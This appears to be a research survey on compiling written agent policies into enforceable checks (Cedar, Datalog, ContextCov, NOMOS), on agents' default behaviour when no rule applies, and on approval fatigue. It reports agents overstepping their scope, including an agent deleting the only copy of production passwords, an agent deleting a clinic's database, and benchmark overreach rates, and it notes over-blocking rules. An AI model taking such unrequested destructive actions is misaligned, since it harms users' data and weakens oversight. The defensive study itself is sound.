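If nobody has labelled `test_northgate`, its record has no `inCustomerUse` field. When the agent asks to delete `test_northgate`, Cedar tries to read that field and produces an error. Cedar's security guide states that an error in a policy "results in that policy being ignored", and a comment in Cedar's source code adds that Cedar currently has no other way of handling errors. With the prohibition ignored, only the permission remains, so Cedar allows the deletion.

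Ignoring a faulty rule is safe when the rule grants a permission, because the request then fails unless another rule allows it. It is dangerous when the rule is a prohibition. The blog One Cloud Please describes the same problem with a rule that blocks requests from outside an administrators' network. If the application leaves out the field saying which network a request came from, Cedar skips the rule and another rule lets the request through. The blog recommends testing whether the field exists before reading it. Applied to the database rule, that gives:

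```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"deleteDatabase",
    resource is Database
)
unless {
    resource has inCustomerUse &&
    resource.inCustomerUse == false
};
```

Cedar now forbids deletion unless the label exists and shows that no customer uses the database. The `has` test comes first. If the label is missing, the test is false, and Cedar stops evaluating the `&&` expression without trying to read the label. The exception then does not apply, so Cedar still forbids deletion.

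| Label on the database | `when` version | `unless` version |
|---|---|---|
| True | Blocked | Blocked |
| False | Allowed | Allowed |
| Missing | Allowed | Blocked |
| Text, such as "no", instead of true or false | Allowed | Blocked |

In the last row, the prohibition still applies because comparing text with `false` in Cedar returns `false`, not an error. The shorter expression `!resource.inCustomerUse`, which means "not in customer use", would produce an error on text, and Cedar would skip the rule again.

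The `unless` version, like the earlier English wording that required confirmation, blocks the deletion of the other twenty-five databases until somebody labels them. The handbook sentence does not include this restriction, so the translator should check with the rule's author.

Cedar has a validator that can catch the unsafe version, but only if the company describes its data accurately. The validator compares rules with a schema, a description of the records and fields that the application uses. If the schema lists `inCustomerUse` as optional, the validator rejects the `when` version for reading the field without first testing for it. If the schema lists the field as required, the validator accepts that version, assuming that every record has the field. By default, the application is responsible for making this true, according to Cedar's guide to validation. If a company adds the field to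 its schema as required on Monday and plans to fill in the records by Friday, the rule passes validation on Monday but does not protect any database that is still unlabelled.

### Checks for rules about code

Many rules in instruction files concern how an agent writes code or which commands it runs, and a decision about access to a resource does not cover these well. ContextCov therefore sorts rules into four kinds and generates a different check for each:

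- Process rules concern commands. The instruction file for Microsoft's code editor VS Code forbids `npm run compile`. ContextCov puts its own small program called `npm` where the system will find it before the real one. This program inspects the command and either stops it or passes it on.
- Source rules concern patterns in the code, such as unnecessary brackets around a single parameter. ContextCov parses each file and searches its structure for the pattern.
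- Some architectural rules concern where files belong or which parts of a program may use which others. ContextCov checks these from file locations and a graph of the program's imports.
- Other architectural rules depend on meaning. VS Code forbids one component from using another's storage keys merely to change that component, and an import graph cannot show whether code does this. A model judges the change and can only issue a warning.

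Like a command denylist, the command check has gaps. An agent could call a program by its full path or use a tool that ContextCov does not monitor. Sharma presents ContextCov as protection against a well-meaning agent's mistakes, not as a security barrier.

Sharma chose to have ContextCov interpret ambiguous rules strictly. If a project's instructions say "Use pnpm", a tool that installs software packages, ContextCov blocks three competing tools throughout the project, even if the person who wrote the rule had only one folder in mind. Sharma argues that developers can correct an excessive ban by making the instruction more precise, whereas a missed violation may go unnoticed. This works as long as developers clarify the rule instead of turning off the check.

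Sharma tested the system on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, which come from real bug reports in 12 Python projects. The bug reports predate modern coding agents, so a model wrote an AGENTS.md file for each project from its contribution guides, settings and automated workflows. ContextCov generated 788 checks from those files. The coding agent worked under three conditions: with the file in its prompt, with a second model reviewing its changes, and with feedback from ContextCov's checks. The last two conditions allowed up to five rounds of feedback.

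| | File in the prompt only | Review by a model | ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final changes without a violation | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Bugs fixed | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |

The compliance results are biased towards ContextCov because its own checks decided what counted as a violation, and an agent that has received feedback from those checks should do better on them. The reviewing model found no problems in 30.1% of the finished changes made with ContextCov and 29.2% of those made with the file alone, so ContextCov made almost no difference on that measure. The 50.3% for model review is also doubtful. Sharma reports identical results for those changes from the checks and from the reviewing model, with 151 clean changes and an average of 1.01 violations, which may be a reporting error.

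The checks also raised false alarms. People examined 384 of the violations that the checks reported in the projects' existing code and judged about 83% to be real. ContextCov's agent fixed 172 bugs, compared with 159 for the agent that had only the file. This improvement is better evidence because the benchmark's own tests measured it.

### Rules that track where data came from

Some prohibitions depend on what happened before an action. Sending an email may be fine when its contents come from a public document, but not when the agent has just read a secret file and a stranger's instructions. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, express such rules in Datalog, a logic language that researchers originally developed for querying databases. Their system, FORGE, records each message, tool call and result, along with the earlier events that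 may have influenced it. One of their rules is

> `Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

Under this rule, FORGE blocks an action *a* if *a* sends something outside the organisation, may depend on untrusted input, and may depend on secret data. Two further rules define `Tainted`. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or if it depends on another tainted event. Datalog can apply the second rule repeatedly, so it finds the connection even if the untrusted input passed through several agents.

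The scheduling company could use a Datalog rule to help check approvals. The rule would forbid deleting a database unless the deletion depends on a confirmation from the support team's account. The agent could not satisfy that rule by entering the head of support's name itself.

Missing facts remain a problem because Datalog treats anything it cannot derive as false. If a rule denies the deletion of databases that customers use, but nobody has recorded that Northgate uses `test_northgate`, FORGE does not apply the rule to a request to delete that database. As in Cedar, the rule's author must require positive evidence that the database is unused.

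In one test, Palumbo and colleagues translated an airline's customer-service policy into Datalog. Average task success across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% when FORGE enforced the rules, although one model did slightly worse. FORGE guarantees that agents obey the formal rules only if it intercepts every relevant action and records events correctly. It does not guarantee that the translation is correct, since a model may omit a clause, invent a rule or misstate a condition. The researchers therefore check that each requirement has at least one rule (coverage) and that the text justifies each rule (faithfulness).

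### Translating the rule back into English

One way to check faithfulness is to translate each rule back into natural language and compare it with the original. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) do this in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, for an access-control standard developed by NIST. Their model fills in a fixed form that records who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. An ordinary program then turns the form into a formal policy, so the same form always produces the same rules.

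To check the result, another program writes each rule as a plain English sentence, and a separate model call judges whether the original text states that rule. Simple checks look for specific mistakes, such as recording "the doctor is shown a list" without giving the doctor permission to view it. A person reviews anything either method flags.

Habib and colleagues tested the system on 714 sentences from software requirements. They judged 95.7% of the translations faithful, allowing for minor problems. The checks flagged 10.5% of the sentences for human review and caught 26 of the 31 with serious errors. In three of the five they missed, the translation had dropped a condition. Only 50 of the extracted rules were prohibitions, compared with 1,036 permissions, so the test gives limited evidence about rules like the one protecting Northgate.

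Comparing meanings catches errors that checks on a policy's structure miss. In an earlier test, researchers altered correct rules to cover too much, for example by replacing a patient's medical identifier with the whole patient record. Structural checks found only 9.2% of these changes because the altered rules were still well formed, while the back-translation method found 90.8%.

A correctly translated rule can still lose its conditions when software enforces it. NIST's reference software cannot evaluate conditions, so a permission that should apply only at certain times always applies. This affected 13.7% of the permissions. Habib and colleagues recommend leaving such permissions out and having the application check them. They keep conditional prohibitions, which then apply all the time. A ban on registering for courses after the deadline would also stop students from registering before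 it.

Back-translation also cannot improve on the original sentence. The `when` version of the Cedar rule would translate back to "Nobody may delete a database that customers use", which matches the handbook almost exactly. The `unless` version would translate back to a ban on deleting any database without a record that it is unused. A judge that compared only the wording might approve the unsafe `when` version and flag the safe `unless` version.

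### What a checker can prove

AWS's service first checks the rules that a model has translated with Cedar's validator, which catches misspelled fields, unknown actions and comparisons between text and numbers. Another tool then converts the rules into mathematical formulas and looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. The service uses any errors to guide a correction. Palumbo and colleagues note that people writing policies in Datalog can also look for contradictions and redundant rules before using a policy.

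These methods can prove facts about every request that fits the schema, which testing a set of examples cannot do. Cedar's developers have proved that a validated rule will not produce most kinds of error on such requests. The exceptions include arithmetic results too large for Cedar to store and references to records that do not exist.

A rule can pass these checks without being what its author meant. If the translator writes `== true` instead of `== false` in the `unless` version, the rule blocks the deletion of every unused database and exempts those that clinics use. The validator and the formula-based checks would still accept it, because it has correct syntax, uses real fields, applies to some requests and not others, and contradicts nothing.

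*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) has a model write a formal specification of the policy, a program that checks whether an agent complies with the policy, and a proof that the program matches the specification. The software tool Lean checks the proof, so a person does not need to inspect the program but must still compare the specification with the policy. If the specification contains the mistaken `true`, the proof only confirms that the program makes the same mistake.

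### Review by a person

A reviewer needs to see the original words beside the rule. ContextCov stores the developer's text, its heading path, the rewritten sentence and the generated code together in a file that developers can edit. Habib and colleagues' system links each rule to its source sentence and gives a reason for each flag the judging model raises. Reviewing only flagged sentences saves a lot of reading, but it makes sense to read the translation of any rule that protects unrecoverable data, even if no check flagged it.

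Many people who know what a rule should protect cannot read Cedar. They can still say what should happen in a particular case, and a program can test whether the rule gives that result. For the customer-database rule, useful cases include a database with a customer, one the support team has confirmed is unused, and one with no label. The mistaken `true` would fail the first two, and the original `when` version would fail the third.

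Test cases for the rule should come from people who know the system's exceptions. An engineer might test the rule on a database whose name begins with `prod_` and on an obviously worthless scratch copy. Someone on the support team would be more likely to ask about an exception such as `test_northgate`.

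## How much of a written policy survives translation

A few well-chosen test cases can show whether one translated rule does what its author meant. But a company's handbook may contain hundreds of rules, and whoever translates them needs to know how much of the original policy the program will enforce.

### Coverage, faithfulness and over-blocking

Researchers use three measures to assess a translated policy. Coverage is the share of written rules that have at least one executable rule in the translation. Faithfulness is whether each executable rule forbids exactly what its author meant to forbid. Over-blocking is the share of acceptable actions that the executable rules stop.

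A translation can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose the scheduling company's whole policy is "Never delete a database that customers use", and an agent tries to delete all twenty-six test databases. Three possible translations give these results:

| Executable rule | Written rules covered | Harmful deletions stopped | Harmless deletions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deleting databases whose names begin with `prod_` | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 25 |
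| No deleting any database | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 25 of 25 |
| No deleting databases listed in an up-to-date customer register | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 25 |

Coverage is complete in every row, but the first rule does nothing for Northgate and the second stops the whole job. Only the third rule is faithful to the written policy, at least for these databases.

Faithfulness is much harder to establish than coverage, which is easy to count. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines a correct translation as one that agrees with the written policy on every decision, in every state the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the policy is ambiguous and often gives no definite decision. Researchers therefore rely on substitutes, such as people's judgments of a sample, agreement with rules that a person wrote, or recordings of agents at work.

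*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, and reports one badly wrong translation from its development. A telecoms policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a ban on sending a payment request while a bill was overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. The rule passed all of the system's structural checks, and a count of coverage would have included the sentence as translated. The researchers found the error when they replayed the rule over recordings of an agent working without rules. It would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

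Other translated rules cannot work. The model turned an instruction to authenticate customers before doing anything else into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two tools that perform authentication. NOMOS's structural checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer. When the researchers turned the checks off in a separate test, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function.

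### Security rules without a built-in control

Developers who write "never" in an instruction file may assume that the product can enforce it. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) measured how often Claude Code has a suitable built-in control, meaning a restriction that users can configure without writing code. Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and extracted 4,661 lines and sentences containing words such as "must" or "never". The model Claude Sonnet 5 classified 870 of these as security rules because breaking them could, for example, expose data, interrupt a system or bypass a required approval.

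A control matched a rule only if it covered the same action, target, condition and approver. It did not count if it would also block many safe actions, so Yan's test combines faithfulness with a limit on over-blocking. The model labelled every rule, and two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180 passages. The result depends on how strictly one applies the definition:

| Who judged, and how | Security rules with a matching control | 95% interval |
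|---|---|---|
| The model, which Yan told to count doubtful cases as matches | 16.6% | 12.5–21.4% |
| One practitioner, accepting any control that could target the rule's command, path or domain | 14.3% | 7.6–23.4% |
| Both practitioners, requiring the control to cover the whole rule | 4.4% | 2.6–6.7% |

Yan treats the strict figure as the main result. By that standard, only about one security rule in 23 has a built-in control that can fully express it.

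The rules that do match usually name a command. A deny rule can enforce "do not run rails credentials", for example. The model's mistakes show why other rules fail. It tended to accept any control that could block the command or path in a rule, even if the control could not express the rest. Yan found four kinds of failure:

- The control cannot express the condition. One project's rule was to run `npm publish`, which releases a package to the public, only when cutting a release. A deny rule would block every publication, and an ask rule would interrupt the legitimate ones too.
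- The rule concerns content. "Never commit secrets" depends on what is inside the files, but permission patterns match only commands and locations.
- The rule depends on meaning or on the state of the system. One file said that "the backend reads but never writes" a value called `portfolio.locked_amount`. A restriction on file paths cannot tell whether an edit adds code that writes the value.
- The rule concerns where data goes. Another file said that only calls to a language model may leave the network. A list of permitted domains restricts the destination but does not express what kind of call the agent is making.

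The customer-database rule would fail for the third reason, because it depends on whether a clinic uses the database.

The boundary between a match and a failure is not always clear. Yan counts an ask rule as a match for "commit and push only when asked", even though the rule would also interrupt a user who had just asked. The two practitioners still agreed on 111 of the 115 rules that both considered security-related. Yan suggests this agreement shows that other people could reproduce the labels with the same guide, but not that the guide separates matches from failures correctly.

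A rule's wording does not show whether it has a matching control. By the model's generous labels, 23% of rules that began with "never" had a match, compared with 19% for "do not" and 25% for "always", and the intervals overlap widely. Claude Code does not show developers which of their rules it could enforce, so they can assume that a rule is enforced when it is only advice to the model.

These figures cover one product at one date, and most of the repositories were recent and little known. The search for words such as "never" was also incomplete, finding 63 of the 95 security rules (66.3%) that a practitioner identified by reading 50 files in full. The rules it missed were often flat statements, such as descriptions of how things must be, and nobody knows whether they have matching controls as often as the rules it found.

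A rule without a built-in control may also still be checkable. In an exploratory analysis, the model classified 51.3% of the 870 rules as checkable by a program with extra code, 20.8% as needing open-ended judgment, and 11.4% as depending on information that the product cannot access. No person checked these labels, so they give only a rough idea of how much extra code could help.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, found a similar pattern in a broader set of rules. They examined 1,361 instructions and prohibitions from 64 popular projects, covering all subjects and not only security:

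| What a check would have to examine | Share of rules |
|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning, communication or style | 17% |
| The contents of files | 38% |
| A single command, file access or network connection | 29% |
| Several events, such as tests before a commit | 16% |

Software could observe what it needs to check 83% of the rules, but only 26.4% of those named every command, path and pattern that a check would need. Most of the others required facts about the project. For example, a program cannot enforce "Run the full test suite before committing" without knowing which command runs the full test suite. Overall, somebody could write a check from the text alone for only about 22% of the rules. For the rest, a translator has to read the repository or know about the current task, and can easily write a plausible rule that doesn't match the original.

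### Simple checks for agents with narrow jobs

Translation works much better when an agent has a small set of tools and a precise policy. Precise policies are rare in research. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security. In 49, the agent received no safety or security rules, and in 19 it received only general goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe". Only seven benchmarks had rules precise enough to verify.

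Hong and colleagues analysed the policies from two of those seven, one for an airline's customer-service agent and one for a car's voice assistant. They also had models write a policy for an assistant that handles medical records. For each requirement, they asked whether ordinary program code could enforce it without a model's judgment. They call such code a symbolic guardrail.

They judged that it could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. Of these, 88 needed only simple checks. For instance, a program can compare the customer's identity with the name on a ticket before cancelling it. The other five required a program to track the order of events or the flow of information.

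Code could not enforce four kinds of requirements: those about the agent's manner, such as staying neutral; those against inventing information; those that set the order of a conversation; and those that relied on common sense. One airline rule was "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it", and a program cannot reliably identify an explicit request.

A company can make such a rule enforceable by changing it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's response exactly matches the word "compensation". This increases coverage but reduces faithfulness, because a customer who writes "I want my money back for the hotel" has asked clearly and would still get nothing. They present this as an engineering trade-off, which seems right as long as the policy's owners know about the change.

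To measure the cost to usefulness, they ran agents with and without the checks. The results for GPT-5 were:

| Agent | Requirements that code could enforce | Runs with a violation, without checks | Tasks completed, without → with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% → 70% |
| Car voice assistant | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% → 72% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% → 67% |

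The airline difference could easily be due to chance, but the other two are unlikely to be. Hong and colleagues suggest that the checks helped because a blocked agent received an error message explaining the problem and could try another way. There were no violations with the checks on, but this was guaranteed because the checks also defined what counted as a violation.

Yu, Kim and Choi found that the loss in task success can be far larger. With NOMOS, an agent did better on airline tasks, and its success on retail tasks barely changed. But in a simulated Slack workspace, its success on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. To defeat malicious instructions hidden in messages, the rules there stopped the agent from writing to any channel, person or web address that the user had not named. But ordinary requests often require an agent to find the right recipient by reading. The same rule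 would have little effect on task success in a job where users always name the recipient.

Hong and colleagues' 74% and Yan's 4.4% are compatible because they measure different things. Yan asked whether a product already has a suitable control, while Hong and colleagues asked whether a programmer could write one. The programmer could also change the tools. The airline's cancellation tool originally took only a ticket number, so Hong and colleagues added the customer's identity as an input to make the comparison possible. They made similar changes to 6 of the 16 airline tools and 6 of the 8 medical ones. A coding agent with a command line is harder to restrict this way, because few of the programs it can run take a customer's identity as an input.

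### A medical-records policy in Cedar

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) automatically translated the medical-records policy into Cedar, the authorization language used above for the customer-database rule. The full policy has 88 rules, some of which do not concern anything the agent can do. Hong and colleagues had written checks by hand for 23 rules. They judged another 11 enforceable, but the benchmark already enforced one of these, and the other ten needed medical knowledge they lacked, such as the right dosage units for different drugs.

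Mondl and colleagues had one model write the Cedar rules. Cedar's tools checked them for errors and contradictions, and another model compared them with the policy. The researchers then replayed recordings of agents doing the benchmark's tasks and counted the runs that the rules would have blocked.

They report that the Cedar rules cover more of the policy than the 23 handwritten checks, but they do not say how many of the 88 rules were translated. The published rule set contains 19 prohibitions that cite the policy and 20 that cite the program code behind Hong and colleagues' tools, which a third model transcribed to make the comparison fairer. The 19 policy-based prohibitions cite 17 numbered clauses, but one clause may contain several of the 88 rules, so these totals do not show which translation covers more.

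The omitted clauses are much like those Hong and colleagues found unenforceable. They include instructions not to guess missing details and not to claim that an action succeeded without checking.

Block rates are a poor substitute for a count. Mondl and colleagues say that their rules consistently blocked a larger share of runs than Hong and colleagues had found unsafe, which they attribute to wider coverage. But when agents sent raw web requests instead of using purpose-built tools, the Cedar rules blocked 30.3% of runs on ordinary tasks, less than the 39.0% that Hong and colleagues had found unsafe.

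The results look very different for runs in which the agent tried to write data, for example by ordering a drug or recording a test result. This table shows how many of those runs the Cedar rules blocked:

| Agent's tools | Ordinary tasks | Tasks designed to provoke violations |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web requests | 89 of 89 (100%) | 34 of 34 (100%) |
| Purpose-built tools | 79 of 84 (94%) | 33 of 33 (100%) |
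| Purpose-built tools with the handwritten checks | 85 of 86 (99%) | 32 of 32 (100%) |

Mondl and colleagues call this a stronger result than the overall block rate, but rules that block too much would also be expected to produce it. On ordinary tasks, the Cedar rules stopped 253 of the 259 runs that attempted a write, although none of those tasks was designed to provoke a violation. A single rule forbidding all writes would have stopped all 259 and scored higher, but it would have made the assistant useless for entering records.

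Many of the blocks may still have been correct, because the policy requires confirmation before every write and agents often skip that step. Mondl and colleagues did not compare the blocked writes with the policy to see which ones it allowed, because they set out to measure coverage, not usefulness. Their method also could not show whether an agent would have recovered from a block, since the agent in a recorded run never receives the error message.

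Two rules fired more often than any others, 416 times each. One requires the agent to restate which patient it means and get the user's confirmation before writing anything. The other forbids any write until the user has confirmed its exact content. The counts are equal because both rules check the same true-or-false value, `pending_write_confirmed`, which another program works out from the conversation. According to comments in the rule file, the value is true if the agent has restated the patient's record number and date of birth and the user confirmed in their last message.

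That value does not quite match either clause. The first clause appears to accept a name and date of birth without a record number, so an agent could follow it and still be unable to write. The second clause is about the content of the entry, such as the drug and the dose, so a user who had confirmed only the patient's identity would satisfy the Cedar rule but not that clause. Both clauses would still be counted as covered, because each has a rule.

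Another rule, which fired 280 times, requires any priority on a request for a test or procedure to be "stat" (immediate). It comes from the benchmark's code, where "stat" was apparently the expected answer. This is almost the opposite of the written policy, under which the agent should not mark anything as urgent unless the user has asked for that. A routine request can satisfy both rules only by leaving the priority out, because "routine" breaks the first and "stat" breaks the second. Mondl and colleagues clearly label which rules came from the code, but the headline block rates include those rules too.

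### Agreement with human-written rules

Another way to evaluate a translation is to compare it with one made by people. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, did this for parts of the EU AI Act, a NIST framework for managing AI risk, the US health-privacy rule and Microsoft's standard for responsible AI. Two people independently marked the passages that contained rules and recorded details such as who must obey each rule, under what conditions and with what exceptions. A senior reviewer settled disagreements. A model then extracted rules from the same documents.

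The model found a rule in 55% to 76% of the passages that people had marked, depending on the document. Its average score for how closely the details matched was only 0.24 to 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1. Datla and colleagues conclude that the model's rules closely match the human ones, but these figures support that only for finding the passages, not for stating what the rules require.

In another test with GPT-5-mini, coverage reached 94% but the average similarity was still only 0.39. Conditions were among the weaker details, at 0.43. The model also tended to drop or soften qualifications, blur the distinctions between "may", "should" and "shall", and mishandle exceptions within exceptions, which matters because a translation that loses an exception forbids something the author meant to allow.

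A translation can be correct despite low similarity, since two people can describe the same rule differently. Datla and colleagues' annotators agreed only moderately on some details, including who a rule applied to. Habib and colleagues argue that requiring an exact match with a reference version makes translations look worse than they are.

High agreement between compiled and handwritten rules can also mislead, because both can contain the same mistake. Under an airline policy in the NOMOS experiments, basic economy flights could not be modified, but customers could upgrade their cabin if they kept the same flights. The system compiled the first clause into a rule against all changes to such bookings, which blocked some legitimate requests. The researchers made the same mistake in their handwritten rules, which agreed with all 228 of the compiled rules' refusals on airline tasks. The researchers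 found the false refusals only after another model checked a sample of refusals against the full policy and they examined the disputed cases.

### Which prohibitions translate well

The studies above support roughly this ranking of prohibitions, from the easiest to translate to the hardest:

| What the prohibition depends on | Example | How well it translates |
|---|---|---|
| A named command or path | "Do not run rails credentials" | Well, often with a built-in control |
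| The inputs to a tool | Cancel only the customer's own ticket | Well, with a short check and a tool that receives the necessary facts |
| The contents of a file | "Never commit secrets" | Fairly well, with a separate scanner |
| Earlier events or the flow of data | Run the full test suite before committing | With more work, using a log of events and facts about the project |
| A fact or approval recorded elsewhere | "Never delete a database that customers use" | Only as well as people keep the record |
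| Meaning, manner or judgment | Offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks | Poorly, unless someone replaces it with a cruder rule |

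## What an agent should do when no rule covers the case

Even a well-translated policy has gaps. The scheduling company had no rule about `test_northgate`, and the agent treated the deletion as allowed because it seemed to fit the request. Experiments suggest that agents usually respond to a gap this way.

### Acting on vague instructions

Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of vague instructions, with 32 versions of each task. The versions combined four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of clarity about the target, and an action that affected either a contained system or a shared one. After each run, a program compared what the agent had changed with a list of what it should have changed.

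Across five combinations of agent and model, the agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, which was more than half of the runs in which they acted. The models were small or are now old, and stronger ones may do better. Vague targets caused the most trouble:

| | Most precise target | Vaguest target |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent acted | 70.9% | 59.5% |
| Of those, did the right thing and nothing more | 67.9% | 8.6% |
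| Of those, changed the wrong object | 9.6% | 75.1% |

When the instruction was vaguest, several objects fit the description, so an agent that acted without asking needed some luck to choose the right one. Yet the agents acted almost as often as when the instruction named the target. Greater potential damage made even less difference, with agents acting in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones.

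When the agents did not act, they asked a question or stopped after describing a plan, and almost never refused outright. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in about 40% of all runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. The rate also varied by product. The same small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a tool for it.

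The agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not consistently as the action became riskier. Ji and colleagues explain that a choice between several objects gives an agent a specific question to ask, while danger alone does not. This may be why an agent would not ask about Northgate. It had found twenty-six databases that matched the request, and nothing about them raised an obvious question.

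### Doing more than the user asked

An agent can also overstep when the instruction is reasonably clear. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user casually asked Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to tidy up a folder. The folder contained two junk files, two project files and `.env.old`, the only copy of some production passwords. Claude Code deleted all five.

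Qu and colleagues call an action overeager if the request does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads a file marked as sensitive. To find out how much a statement of scope helps, they wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included a passage setting out what the user consented to. The rise from 0.0% to 17.1% that Rashidi cites comes from this test, with Claude Code running the Chinese model GLM-4.6:

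| Model in Claude Code | With the scope stated | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The size of this effect is uncertain. When the researchers also varied the style of the prompt, the clutter in the folder and other features, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. A second version of the MiniMax test without the scope gave 6.6% instead of 21.1%. Even so, stating the scope takes little effort and probably helps.

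In a larger test of 500 scenarios, the product mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent that tends to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, although the researchers excluded its runs that timed out.

A follow-up paper, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), makes it harder to credit OpenHands' habit of asking. It reports unrequested actions in 19.5% of 10,000 harmless tasks, with the highest rate, 57.2%, for OpenHands running GLM-5. SNARE steers its runs towards situations that most often cause trouble and adds pressure to the prompts, so these figures do not show how often agents overstep in ordinary work. It also counts unrequested file additions and deletions that the earlier test could miss. Even so, a product that looks safe on one benchmark may not be safe on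 another.

Permissions do not prevent this kind of mistake, because an agent that may delete the junk files in a folder can usually delete `.env.old` too. A policy written for each task can be narrower, but its author still has to know which file matters. Among the access-control papers in the survey, Rashidi found none that addressed such overreach on harmless tasks.

### Five possible defaults

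A company can choose in advance what an agent should do when no rule applies. There are five main options:

| Default | Where it works best | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Allow whatever no rule forbids | A disposable copy of the system | Every forgotten prohibition becomes a permission |
| Forbid whatever no rule allows | A narrow job with few tools | Useful work stops until someone extends the list |
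| Ask a person | A rare, serious step, with someone available who knows the answer | Delays, and careless approvals if the agent asks too often |
| Take only reversible steps | Files under version control, or data with tested backups | Some jobs require permanent changes, and some harm occurs before anyone can undo it |
| Rely on the model's judgment | Everyday choices that general experience covers | Less predictable behaviour, and mistakes about facts the model does not know |

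A reversible first step would have worked well for the scheduling company. If the agent had disconnected all twenty-six databases and planned to delete them two weeks later, Northgate's receptionists would probably have called the support team on the first morning. The clinic would have lost access for an hour or two, but it would not have lost any data.

Better tools can make it easier to work reversibly. Rashidi describes a system that can return an agent's environment to an earlier state within milliseconds, and another that groups actions into units that succeed or fail as a whole. In its own tests, the second system undid every unit it needed to. Such tools are most useful for changes inside an environment they control.

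Products can combine these defaults, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. In this mode, the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without further review, because developers can check the edits through version control. A classifier reviews only riskier actions, such as shell commands. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product prompts the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

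### Approval fatigue

People may stop reading an agent's questions, so asking may not be a reliable default for dangerous actions. Ji and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate, which has since risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers to see whether they would notice a dangerous request. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which they did not run. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

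The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own data at risk, so developers may be more careful with their own systems. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that auto mode works. But the commands in this study were easier to recognise as destructive than Northgate's deletion would have been, and someone who approves an obviously destructive command is unlikely to question `dropdb test_northgate`.

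Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, a model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may do riskier work.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. Some of those rejections surely concern software design rather than safety. Still, the difference suggests that an agent should ask once about a list of twenty-six databases instead of asking twenty-six times. It should also ask the support team, since even a careful engineer would probably have approved the whole list.

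### Rules and judgment in the developers' documents

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its models to have. For most decisions, they prefer to cultivate good judgment and explain the reasons behind any rules, because rules cannot anticipate every situation and following one rigidly can defeat its purpose. They also say that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and are harder for someone to talk a model out of.

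They give two arguments for this. The first is that Claude is capable enough to deserve the kind of trust people give experienced professionals. The second is that training a model on a narrow rule can also affect its behaviour elsewhere. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this does not benefit the user, may learn that protecting itself matters more than helping people.

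OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) emphasizes written defaults more. It accepts that a model could in theory derive some of them from general principles, but argues that doing so during a conversation is impractical and makes the model less predictable. The spec gives each instruction a level of authority. Nobody can override the "root" rules, most of which are prohibitions, while context alone can override a "guideline". If two root principles conflict, the model should default to inaction.

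Anthropic has seven absolute prohibitions, on things such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, while OpenAI leaves a lot to the model's interpretation. But neither company's absolute rules cover a routine mistake with a clinic's database, and both give general advice for such cases. OpenAI uses the example of an assistant that deletes every file after a request to "clean up my desktop". It recommends considering which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, asking when appropriate, and taking extra care with actions that are hard to reverse.

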